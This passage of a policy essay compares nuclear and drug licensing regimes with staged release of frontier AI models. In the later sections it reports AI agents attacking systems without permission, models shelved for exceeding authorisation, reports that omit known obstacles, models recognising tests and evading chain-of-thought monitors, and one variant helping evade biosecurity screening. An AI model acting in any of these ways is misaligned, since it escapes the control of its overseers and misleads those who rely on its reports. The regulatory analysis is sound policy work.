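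The unions argued, in effect, that the Commission could not be trusted to ignore the company's enormous investment when making its final decision. Brennan replied that the company had long known it was building at its own risk, and that everyone agreed the Commission had no authority to consider the investment. "It may be that an operating license will never be issued," he wrote. Even with a licence, the company could reach full power only in several steps, each with a public hearing. This is much like a staged release in which the regulator controls every stage.

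Justice William O. Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, thought the law required the safety finding before construction began. He wrote that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would be on its side, and "No agency wants to be the architect of a 'white elephant.'" He relied partly on a Senate debate in which Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry. Humphrey withdrew an amendment after the senator in charge of the bill assured him that a construction permit and a licence were equivalent. The majority thought this exchange concerned only the procedure for issuing permits.

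Brennan mainly described the Commission's powers, while Douglas predicted how officials would use them. The judgment therefore established that a provisional finding need not bind the regulator, but it could not show how often a regulator would refuse a finished plant.

### What happened to finished plants

The Detroit company got permission to operate, and its reactor, Fermi 1, started up in 1963. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some fuel melted. Nobody was hurt, and the reactor ran again from 1970 until it closed in 1972. The accident does not prove that the Commission gave in to pressure, because a careful and impartial reviewer could have missed the same fault.

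The best-known refusal came in January 1984. A licensing board of the NRC, which had by then taken over reactor licensing, refused an operating licence for the Byron plant in Illinois when its first reactor was nearly complete. The board had lost confidence in how the owner, Commonwealth Edison, checked its contractors' work, especially the electrical work. In May, an appeal board sent the case back for the licensing board to consider a large reinspection programme. The licensing board authorised the licence in October, and the plant began operating the following year.

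Byron is better evidence that a regulator can refuse a nearly finished plant than that the refusal will last. This rare refusal lasted only nine months, which someone who agrees with Douglas could cite in support of his view. But the evidence also changed in that time, because the board had objected to poor checking and the owner responded with more checking. A regulator that ignored the money already spent could therefore have reached both decisions.

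Formal refusals also give an incomplete picture because some projects end before the final decision. In November 1982, the NRC stopped safety-related construction at the Zimmer plant in Ohio over serious problems with quality control. Its owners said it was about 97% complete, but in the month of the Byron refusal they decided to convert it to burn coal, so the NRC never had to refuse the licence.

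### Settling the site and the design first

Under the two-step system, a builder could not be sure of getting an operating licence until it had spent the money to build the plant. In 1989 the NRC added another route that moves most decisions to the start of the process. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations under *Licenses, Certifications, and Approvals for Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as Part 52. A company can get an early site permit, which approves a location, before it has chosen a reactor. Separately, a reactor manufacturer can get a design certification for a standard design that can be built at many sites. A combined licence then authorises both construction and operation, subject to conditions.

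Part 52 deals with the gap between separately approved parts through a legal form of the assume-guarantee method, in which each approval states what it assumes about the other part. A design certification lists the features of a hypothetical site, such as how strongly the ground may shake in an earthquake, and an early site permit lists the features of a hypothetical reactor. Suppose the design allows for shaking of 0.3 g (three-tenths of the acceleration of gravity), but the permit records that the actual site could experience 0.4 g. Even if the design and the site each have full approval, the mismatch has to be dealt with before the reactor can be built there.

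Once the NRC has approved a part, it gives up some of its freedom to change its mind. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of standard design certifications*, it must treat the matters it resolved in certifying a design as resolved when it licenses a plant that uses the design. It may change the certification only through a formal rulemaking, with public comment, and only if the change does at least one of these things:

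- brings the design or the plants into compliance with the rules that applied when the NRC certified it
- is necessary for adequate protection of public health and safety or of national security
- removes an unnecessary burden while maintaining protection
- supplies design details that the certification left for later
- corrects a material error
- substantially improves safety, reliability or security, by enough to justify the cost
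- makes certified designs more standardised.

The NRC can always act on a danger that threatens adequate protection, without first weighing the cost to existing plants. But if it only believes that a somewhat safer design is possible, it must show that the improvement is substantial and worth the money. Ordering a change at a single plant is harder still, because the change must be necessary for adequate protection or for compliance with the original rules, and special circumstances must also justify treating that plant differently from others of its design.

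The Code of Federal Regulations' *Finality of early site permit determinations* gives early site permits similar protection. When a company later applies to build, objectors can argue that the reactor does not fit the permit or that the company has broken the permit's terms. They can also raise significant new information about the environmental effects of building and running the plant. They cannot simply repeat an argument the NRC has already rejected.

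The last check is whether the company built what the NRC approved. Each combined licence lists inspections and tests, with measurable criteria for passing them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operation under a combined license*, the plant may not operate until the NRC finds that these criteria are met. To get a hearing, an objector must provide initial evidence that the plant fails a criterion and that the failure would endanger adequate protection of the public. While a hearing is pending, the NRC must let the plant run if it finds that interim operation would be safe enough. Another provision of the Code lets the NRC find some criteria met when it issues the combined licence, and that finding is final.

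Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia went through this process, and the NRC made the final findings in August 2022 and July 2023. Their licensing also showed that finality restricts the builder, who needs the NRC's agreement to depart from the most protected parts of a certified design. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC now thinks some of the changes requested at Vogtle may not have been important to safety. In July 2026, the NRC proposed giving builders more freedom to make such changes. It also proposed that greater standardisation should no longer be a ground for changing a certified design itself.

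The July proposal would also end the fixed lifetime of early site permits, currently at most 20 years. A company could keep an approved site in reserve indefinitely, but findings that go out of date, such as those based on population or earthquake data, would lose their finality after 20 years unless the company updated them. This is a good way to combine lasting and short-lived findings in one permit. An AI regulator could likewise let a finding about a company's identity checks stand for years while a finding about jailbreaks lapses after a few months.

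Finality also makes later reviews faster. The NRC's new hearing rules apply to disputes it announces from 3 December 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* explains that, under these rules, a combined licence application usually gets a simpler hearing if it relies on a certified design. A new reactor without an approved design normally gets the most complex kind of proceeding, on an 18-month schedule.

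An earlier approval can also be useful without being final. In October 2026, the NRC issued a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences directly use earlier authorisations of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Opponents feared that this would bypass civilian oversight, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC answered that it must still review each application independently and that applicants must meet the same requirements as before. The imagined regulator could likewise treat its own early clearance as evidence it may reuse but need not accept.

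### German partial permits

German law required more for the first approval. A company could build a nuclear plant under a series of partial permits, each covering a stage of construction or operation. Before issuing any of them, the state authority had to make a provisional positive judgment on the whole plant, based on a preliminary examination showing that the complete plant would meet the conditions for construction and operation.

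The Federal Administrative Court held in its 1985 Wyhl decision that this provisional judgment is a binding part of the permit. It stops binding the authority if the facts or the law change, or if detailed examination of a later part shows that the judgment was wrong. Once a partial permit can no longer be challenged in court, objectors cannot oppose later permits with facts that they raised, or could have raised, against the earlier one. Neighbours who doubt the whole project therefore have good reason to sue at the beginning.

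The danger of this arrangement became clear at Mülheim-Kärlich, near Koblenz. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate issued the first partial permit in January 1975. Because of a geological fault, the builders then moved the reactor building about 70 metres and changed its layout. Construction continued for years alongside litigation. The plant entered commercial operation in August 1987, after its owners had spent about 7 billion Deutschmarks. It shut down on 9 September 1988, when the Federal Administrative Court annulled the first partial permit because the state had not made a proper provisional judgment on the plant as it was going to be built.

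The state issued a replacement permit for Mülheim-Kärlich in 1990. A court annulled that too, the Federal Administrative Court upheld the annulment in 1998, and the plant never produced power again. The energy company RWE sued the state for damages. Under Germany's 2000 agreement to end nuclear power, RWE dropped its lawsuit and its licence application, and in return could generate an additional 107.25 terawatt-hours of electricity at other plants.

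The court found that the first decision lacked a necessary judgment and that the later permits could not make up for it. It did not find that the finished plant was unsafe. Under the American two-step system, the same defect would probably have mattered less by 1988, because the operating licence would have rested on its own definitive finding about the finished plant. The German approach gives a developer more assurance at the start, but a mistake in the first approval can invalidate every later approval that depends on it.

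If the imagined regulator followed the German rule, it would have had to form at least a preliminary view about public release before clearing the thirty firms. That would warn the developer if the regulator already thought a public launch unlikely to be acceptable. But the regulator would not yet know what filters the public version would have, and a design change could make its view worthless, as happened near Koblenz.

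### Makena and accelerated approval

Under accelerated approval, the FDA can provisionally approve a drug for a serious condition if the drug affects a measure, such as tumour size, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then usually run a confirmatory trial to show that the benefit exists. This brings useful drugs to patients years earlier, but some patients will take drugs that do not work.

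In February 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had previously delivered early. In the main trial, which enrolled 463 women, 37% of those who received the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those who received a placebo. The FDA accepted the lower rate of early births as a reasonable sign that the drug would also make babies healthier.

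Results from the confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women came out in 2019. Of the women who received the drug, 11.0% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those who received the placebo. Serious complications occurred in 5.6% of babies in the drug group and 5.0% in the placebo group. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance. Defenders of the drug argued that many participants lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth, so the trial might have missed a benefit for American women at higher risk. This hypothesis was reasonable, but it did not provide the evidence the FDA had required.

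An FDA advisory committee voted nine to seven in October 2019 to recommend withdrawing the drug's approval. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal a year later, and the company asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. In March 2023, the company offered to stop selling the drug after a wind-down period. The FDA withdrew approval with immediate effect on 6 April 2023, about four years after the trial results and twelve years after the approval.

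The FDA could already withdraw an accelerated approval if a confirmatory trial failed, without proving that the drug was harmful or even useless, but the procedure was slow. In a law signed in December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and required companies to report on their progress every 180 days. The law also replaced the formal hearing for contested withdrawals with a quicker procedure. The company gets an explanation, a meeting with the head of the FDA or a deputy, and a written appeal, and the public can comment.

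Makena shows why a provisional approval should specify how and when it could end. If the imagined regulator clears the thirty firms before its hacking tests are complete, it should also set when the tests will finish, what result would end the clearance, and how quickly access would stop. A trial already under way at approval is also much harder to postpone than one the company has only promised.

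### Approving changes in advance

The same 2022 law also covers products that change after approval. A medical device manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan, which specifies future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make changes that follow the plan without another application. Under FDA guidance for devices that use AI, the plan should include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

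Suppose a company sells software that detects signs of a stroke in brain scans. Its FDA-authorised plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from new hospitals, provided that each new version still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms than before. Under the plan, the company could not release a version that finds only 93% of the strokes, or one that also looks for tumours, since the FDA authorised neither tumour detection nor a test for it.

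The plan covers versions that do not exist yet, but only within limits the regulator has examined. Manufacturers often bring a new device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under such a plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. This prevents a series of small changes from gradually shifting the standard, as does the stricter reading of the EU's rule on safe reference models.

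For a frontier model, a plan like this could cover replacement filters that block at least as many attacks as the old ones in an agreed test, or new data centres with the same security. It would cover the always-on agents that OpenAI added to Astra only if the developer had foreseen them and the regulator knew how to test them. The FDA's approach depends on a stated use for the device, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

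### The five regimes compared

| | Settled early | What can reopen it | Who must show what | Who pays for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US reactors, two steps** | Permission to build, on a provisional safety finding | Little need to reopen it, since operation needs a new finding | The applicant must show that the finished plant is safe | The builder, and its customers if it can pass on the cost |
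| **US reactors, Part 52** | Site, standard design, and most of the conditions for operation | Listed grounds, including adequate protection and material error | The NRC must justify a change; objectors to operation need initial evidence | Mostly the builder or operator |
| **German partial permits** | One stage, with a provisional judgment on the whole plant | New facts or law, detailed review of a later part, or a successful lawsuit | The applicant must satisfy the authority; a challenger must show a legal defect | The operator, possibly with a claim against the state |
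| **Accelerated approval** | Permission to sell, on evidence that predicts a benefit | A failed or neglected confirmatory trial, among other grounds | The company must confirm the benefit | The company loses sales; patients and insurers have already paid for the drug |
| **Change control plans** | Specified future changes and the tests for them | A change outside the plan needs a new review | The manufacturer must test and document each change | Mostly the manufacturer |

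The more a licensing regime settles early, the more detailed its rules for reopening those decisions need to be. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission could promise almost nothing, so it needed hardly any grounds for changing its mind. The NRC promises a good deal under Part 52, so it needs a list of exceptions and a final inspection. A regulator that promises a lot without such a list will probably end up in court over whether it can reopen a decision.

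### Where the comparison with AI fails

A reactor without fuel cannot melt down, so the Supreme Court could treat construction as the company's own financial risk. A frontier model, however, can be dangerous during development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any decision about releasing them. Letting developers build at their own risk is a poor rule when the public shares that risk. Salvador's approval before training suits this problem better, though the regulator would have to judge a model whose abilities nobody had yet measured.

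Speed is another difficulty. The dispute over the Detroit reactor took more than five years from application to judgment, and the judgment settled only the construction permit. OpenAI, by contrast, began releasing Astra eight weeks after it released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026. Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Change control plans can reduce the number of reviews, but they work best for the small, predictable updates that least need a regulator's attention.

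Part 52 also relies on standards that AI does not yet have. Engineers broadly agree on how to measure pressure, radiation dose and the strength of steel, so it is usually fair to judge a certified design by the rules that applied when it was certified. Tests of AI models improve within months, as AISI's harder hacking exercise showed, and a model, unlike steel, may behave differently because it recognises the test. If a regulator made the results of today's AI tests as final as a design certification, a developer could hold the regulator to a method that evaluators had already abandoned.

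Copying is a serious problem for any regime that relies on withdrawal. Germany could shut down Mülheim-Kärlich because it was a single plant. The FDA could stop legal sales of Makena, and every dose already sold would eventually be used up or expire. Nobody can recall published model weights, so provisional approval makes little sense for downloadable models. Hosted models are much closer to medicines in this respect, as long as nobody steals the weights.

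In one way, AI developers have a weaker claim to early certainty than reactor builders. Finality protects people who must spend billions on a structure that is nearly useless if the last decision goes against them. A developer refused a public launch may lose much revenue, but it can still sell the model to approved firms, retrain it, or use the same computers for another model. It can also often reapply in weeks with better safeguards, while a nuclear plant's owners may have to tear out concrete. The case for giving a frontier model's early clearance the protection of Part 52 is therefore poor. The Atomic Energy Commission's approach suits it better, with a written warning to the developer that clearance for thirty firms does not guarantee approval for public release.

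## Whether early approval makes later refusal harder

A written warning would leave the regulator legally free to refuse the public launch. In 1961, Justice Douglas worried that officials with that freedom would not use it. That concern is about behavior, so psychology, the history of other regulators and AI's short record are all relevant.

### How the pressure to approve builds up

After four months, the thirty firms have changed how they work. A power company's security team may have let the licence for its old scanning software lapse, and newer staff may never have used that software. The developer has reserved computing capacity and signed contracts for a public launch. All of these people can truthfully tell the regulator how a refusal would harm them, and they have good reason to do so. Most of the people a bad launch would harm don't know that the regulator is considering one.

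A refusal can also raise awkward questions about the early approval. If the regulator refuses the public launch because the model attacks targets it has no permission to touch, someone will ask why thirty firms may keep using it. The regulator must then either withdraw their access too or explain why the model is acceptable for them but not for the public, and it can avoid that choice by approving the launch.

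In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to play an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Students who chose a division to fund and then learned that it had done badly gave it, on average, about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who learned that somebody else had made the failed choice gave the division about $9 million. Staw called this escalation of commitment. In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues pooled several decades of such studies and also found more escalation among people who were responsible for the first decision.

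Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), offers evidence much closer to the case of a safety regulator than experiments on students with imaginary money. Carpenter argues that the agency's power depends largely on its reputation for careful judgement. When the FDA approves a drug, it publicly risks some of that reputation, and a later withdrawal looks like an admission of error. His formal models therefore treat approval as a decision the agency can hardly take back. Waiting brings more evidence but also makes patients and companies angrier, so the agency approves once the value of waiting for more evidence no longer outweighs that pressure.

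This account predicts that a regulator will be cautious before an approval and stubborn after it. A small first approval could remove the caution, since the regulator might clear the thirty firms on thin evidence because there are so few of them. It might then find that decision just as embarrassing to reverse as a larger one.

It is hard to prove that an agency's concern for its reputation caused any particular delay. The diabetes drug Rezulin could cause fatal liver failure. Its British seller withdrew it in December 1997, about two months after putting it on sale, but it stayed on the American market until the FDA asked for its withdrawal in March 2000. Critics thought the FDA was defending its own decision to approve the drug. David Graham, an FDA drug safety scientist, told the Senate in 2004 that the reviewers who had approved a drug were typically the greatest obstacle to acting on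 its dangers. But withdrawing Rezulin before 1999 would have left some patients without a close substitute, which is a legitimate reason to hesitate. Two newer drugs of the same type reached American patients that year, and they seemed to offer the same benefit with less risk to the liver.

### Reasons to hesitate and sunk costs

The regulator can sort these losses by asking which it could still avoid by leaving the system in place. Suppose the power company would need two months to reinstall its old scanner and retrain its staff, and attackers could exploit undiscovered flaws in the meantime. Withdrawal would cause that exposure, so the exposure is a reason against withdrawal. The $5 million the company has already spent connecting the model to its network is a sunk cost. It should not affect the decision, and neither should the money the developer spent training the model.

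Unlike money the developer has already spent, its future revenue should count in the regulator's decision about a public launch, but only once. If the regulator has already included those sales in the benefits of launching, it cannot add their loss as a cost of refusing.

A regulator's reputation matters because companies might stop seeking approvals if frequent reversals meant they could no longer rely on them. But an official's fear of looking foolish is not a reason to keep a dangerous system on sale. Never withdrawing an approval would also damage the regulator's reputation, because customers learn very little from an approval that no evidence can end.

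### Why staging can make refusal easier

Defenders of staged release can accept most of this and still deny that staging is the problem. If the regulator had allowed a full launch at the start, it would face the same pressures with hundreds of millions of users instead of thirty firms. It is therefore fairer to compare refusing a system after a limited release with recalling it after a full launch than with refusing it before anyone had used it. Rezulin also fits this argument, because the British withdrawal came before many patients could have grown used to the drug.

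The early stage also gives the regulator evidence from actual use, which can help it justify a later refusal. Before any release, the regulator can justify a refusal only with test results and forecasts. After four months, it may be able to show that the model attacked a bank's supplier without permission, which is much easier to explain to a minister or a newspaper.

Staged release also makes a refusal less drastic. If the regulator refuses wider release for reasons that apply only to the public, the thirty firms can keep using the system, and the refusal does not imply that the first decision was wrong.

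### A model of the reversal cost

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous. Releasing it to everyone gains 10 points if it is safe and loses 100 if it is dangerous. Refusing it outright is worth zero. Immediate full release is then worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12

The regulator could run a trial first. Suppose the trial flags 90% of dangerous systems and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. There are four possible outcomes:

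| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Trial flags it** | 8% | 18% |
| **Trial does not flag it** | 72% | 2% |

If the regulator withdraws every flagged system and releases the rest, and withdrawal costs nothing, staging is worth

0.72 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 5.2

Suppose withdrawal subtracts *R* points. The trial flags a system 26% of the time, so staging is worth 5.2 − 0.26*R*. This falls to zero when *R* reaches 20. If *R* is higher, the regulator would do better to refuse the system without a trial.

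Once the trial has flagged a system, the chance that the system is dangerous rises from 20% to about 69% (0.18 ÷ 0.26). Releasing it anyway would be worth about 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 100, or −66. Withdrawing it has a value of −*R*, so withdrawal is better if *R* is below about 66.

| Reversal cost *R* | Value of staging | Best choice before the trial | Best choice after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.2 | Run the trial | Withdraw |
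| 10 | +2.6 | Run the trial | Withdraw |
| 40 | −5.2 | Refuse outright | Withdraw |
| 80 | −12 | Refuse outright | Release anyway |

If *R* lies between 20 and 66, the regulator should not have started the trial but should still withdraw a flagged system. Before the trial, it could have avoided the loss from withdrawal completely by refusing, so even 20 points was too much to risk. After a flag, it has to weigh that loss against a danger more than three times as likely as before. Someone who has just realised how large the loss will be may easily conclude, wrongly, that it is too late to stop.

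Above 66, early approval does bind the regulator, because a flag no longer changes what the regulator should do. The trial then amounts to a delayed full release and is worth the same −12.

The model excludes any harm done during the trial itself. If a dangerous system did 5% of its full harm in that time, staging would lose a further point on average (0.2 × 5), and the highest acceptable *R* would fall from 20 to about 16. For a system that could break out of its test environment or help someone make a pathogen, the trial could do much more than 5% of the harm.

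The result also depends on what share of dangerous systems the trial catches. If it caught less than 64% of them, with the same rate of false alarms, staging would be worse than refusing outright, even if withdrawal had no downside. A partner stage that deliberately excludes attackers could easily catch less than 64% of the systems that are dangerous because of misuse.

Reversal costs tend to grow as well. Suppose *R* starts at 5 and rises by 5 a month as firms come to depend on the system. A two-month trial would end with *R* at 15 and be worth starting, but a six-month trial would end with *R* at 35 and be worth starting only if the extra months made it much more accurate.

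The figure of 5.2 assumes the regulator acts on every flag. If nobody loses anything by a withdrawal but the regulator ignores a share *q* of the flags, staging is worth 5.2 − 17.2*q*, which is negative once *q* exceeds about 30%. Escalation of commitment could therefore make staging's value negative even in this case.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra gives some support to the view that companies commit themselves early. In August 2026, while still testing whether the model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI said it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). It began the release less than four weeks later. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards in that time, so the statement may have been a reasonable forecast. Still, a refusal would have surprised staff and investors who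 had heard the statement.

OpenAI then refused to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product. On 28 September, the day before its developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model also reported on its own work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra did.

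The fault seems to have resulted partly from an improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the new model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful if it asks the owner for access when a password blocks it, but more dangerous if it tries to get around the password.

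The decision shows that having one model on sale does not force a developer to release the next. But this refusal was unusually easy, with *R* close to zero in the model above. Customers could go on using GPT-6 Astra, so hardly anyone had to give up a tool they depended on. OpenAI also kept much of its investment. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says the company planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, find the cause of the problem, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour.

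OpenAI also had its own reasons to look careful that week. It had just paused training of its most capable models, and Florida's attorney general had asked a state court to stop it from training new ones without independent oversight. But no outside body made the decision, so the case provides little evidence about whether a regulator would have refused.

The refusal lasted 50 days, if it ended with the release of the next version of Astra. OpenAI released that version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access.

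Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when it reported on its work. Poor reporting had also been a complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra. The September press accounts give no scores for that model, so it is hard to say how much of the problem OpenAI had fixed.

### Each model as the standard for the next

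OpenAI routinely describes new models by comparing them with old ones. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In September 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the GPT-6 Astra card as appendices. In October, it documented GPT-6.1 Terra in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

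An addendum doesn't have to mean less testing. The one for Terra has its own sections on jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment, and it makes sense not to describe the same safeguards twice. But once a regulator has accepted GPT-6 Astra, it will find it hard to refuse a successor with similar scores. The developer can ask what has changed, and a rival can complain of unfair treatment if the regulator refused its weaker model.

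Comparison with the previous model made the standard stricter for GPT-6.1 Astra. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that Sam Altman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that it set "a new standard" for safety. Less than four weeks later, its successor's worse results were an obvious problem. A fixed standard that both models met would have let GPT-6.1 Astra through despite those results.

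Judging a new model by comparison with an approved one carries over any mistake in the original judgement. If GPT-6 Astra was too dangerous to release, an equally dangerous successor would still pass. Equal scores may also hide a growing risk. If both models exceed their instructions in one task out of 1,000, but customers give the new one ten times as many tasks, there will be ten times as many incidents.

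Tests can also become less informative between generations. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Zvi argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. His conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, since a model that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it. But a regulator that treated equal scores as proof of equal safety would be assuming that the model does behave the same way.

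Developers can also tighten access from one generation to the next. Daybreak Blue customers had been able to use GPT-6 Astra with fewer restrictions than the public, but when the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra launched, OpenAI planned to offer it with reduced cybersecurity refusals only to the smaller Daybreak Red group.

### When an outside body said no

The closest case to a regulator refusing a later stage came in April 2026, when about 50 organisations were using Claude Mythos Preview and Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that the White House opposed the plan. Officials had concerns about security, and some feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve about 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model.

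The security concern had some basis. *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release.

The government was an early user of Mythos, and its reliance on the system gave officials worried about computing power a reason to refuse the next stage. This reverses the usual argument that dependence makes later refusal harder. Early customers may not want a wider release if it means sharing scarce capacity or losing an advantage over competitors.

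The opposition did not last long. By June, Anthropic had announced that it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice as many as it had proposed in April. It is unclear whether officials changed their minds or Anthropic found enough computing power to satisfy them.

Later government restrictions were also brief. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, 18 days after they began. GPT-5.6 reached the public after a 13-day preview. Each time, the government showed that it could slow or stop access. No outside body is known to have issued a lasting refusal of a later stage.

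This only weakly supports Douglas's view. The record covers less than a year, and hardly any outside body has had the power to refuse. The delays may have ended because officials gave in or because developers answered their concerns. In the Mythos and GPT-5.6 cases, the government would also have been refusing people who had never had access, so reversal would mostly have been easy.

It is unclear whether the White House considers itself an approver. In July, an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' AI releases, while other sources told CNBC that the administration was deciding who could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC story). A government that denies having approved anything has less reputation to defend when it changes course, but it also has no approval letter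 in which to set a limit or an end date.

### Keeping the later decision open

A regulator that wants to remain able to refuse later can make withdrawal easier, which lowers *R*, or make itself more likely to act on bad news, which lowers *q*. It can also improve the evidence it acts on.

An approval letter can name the model version, the thirty firms, the tools and the safeguards, and state that it expresses no view on public access. This prevents the developer from presenting a narrow decision as a general one. Evaluators already limit their findings this way. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns in its abstract that the tests ran with safeguards disabled and do not reflect performance in public deployment. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 limits trusted access to "the approved domain and use".

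Putting an approval's scope in writing means repeated paperwork. In the four weeks after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added two more models to its card and connected Astra to always-on agents, so a letter that named every tool might have needed several replacements. Written scope also doesn't help a firm that has already discarded its old software.

If an approval expires after a fixed period, the regulator has to act to continue it and can end it by doing nothing, without announcing that the first decision was wrong. The European Union uses this approach for medicines that it approves on incomplete evidence. Their conditional authorisations last one year and must be renewed to continue.

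Firms cannot safely plan beyond an expiry date, and a bank could lose access to a model simply because a review was late. Deadlines can also distort judgement. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed their data. A one-year approval is probably too long for AI anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and at that pace a one-year approval would span four or five releases.

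The regulator can list changes, such as further training, a new filter or access to new tools, that suspend an approval until certain tests are repeated. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case in which retesting found an improvement before launch. SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported four days later that one early variant, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the corresponding variant refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch.

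The fault mattered because it left the filters as the only barrier, although customers might never have noticed it, since the variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout. The retest cannot show how well the correction works against requests unlike those in SecureBio's test, and a final report four days before launch leaves little time for another correction.

Retesting takes developers' time and the attention of a small number of evaluators. It also fails if the developer can decline it. Anthropic chose not to submit Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, a first for a major model according to the law firm Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A regulator that wants retesting has to make it a condition of the original approval.

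If the regulator states before the trial which result would block the public launch, it will find it harder to explain away a bad result. In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people put less money into a failing project if they had first set a minimum target for it. Developers also benefit because they know what they have to achieve. OpenAI's capability thresholds are an existing example, though the company can rewrite them. The White House's testing framework is a weaker example because it is unpublished, so the public cannot check a decision against it.

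Fixed criteria can become outdated quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardest hacking test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it. Evaluators may also disagree about whether a model meets a criterion. OpenAI found little progress in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities, while Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. The regulator therefore needs to specify the test and the tester as well as the score, and keep the power to act on dangers the test misses.

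A final decision-maker who did not approve the first stage has less to defend. In a 1997 study of 132 Californian banks over nine years, Staw and two colleagues found that banks wrote off more bad loans after senior managers had left, which suggests that managers were slow to admit that loans they had made were bad. The European Medicines Agency has one committee that recommends new drugs for approval and another that reviews the safety of drugs already on sale, though the first committee usually still has a say in the outcome of those reviews.

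A new decision-maker at the later stage has to learn the case from the beginning, which takes time, and may judge the evidence differently for no good reason. This arrangement is therefore the least predictable for a developer, and it achieves little if both decision-makers answer to the same person. The plan to move CAISI officials to the White House has a similar drawback, because it would bring the testers closer to people whose first decision they might have to contradict.

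**Tested means of withdrawal.** Testing withdrawal in advance reduces the actual disruption a reversal causes. The thirty firms could keep their old tools in working order and switch to them for a day every few months. The regulator would then learn how long a withdrawal takes and what breaks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already places a similar duty on banks and other financial firms, which must have tested exit plans for the technology suppliers that support their important functions.

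In the model, cutting *R* from 40 to 10 raises the value of staging from −5.2 to +2.6, so the preparations would be worth up to 7.8 points. Firms would pay for most of them by maintaining software they might never use.

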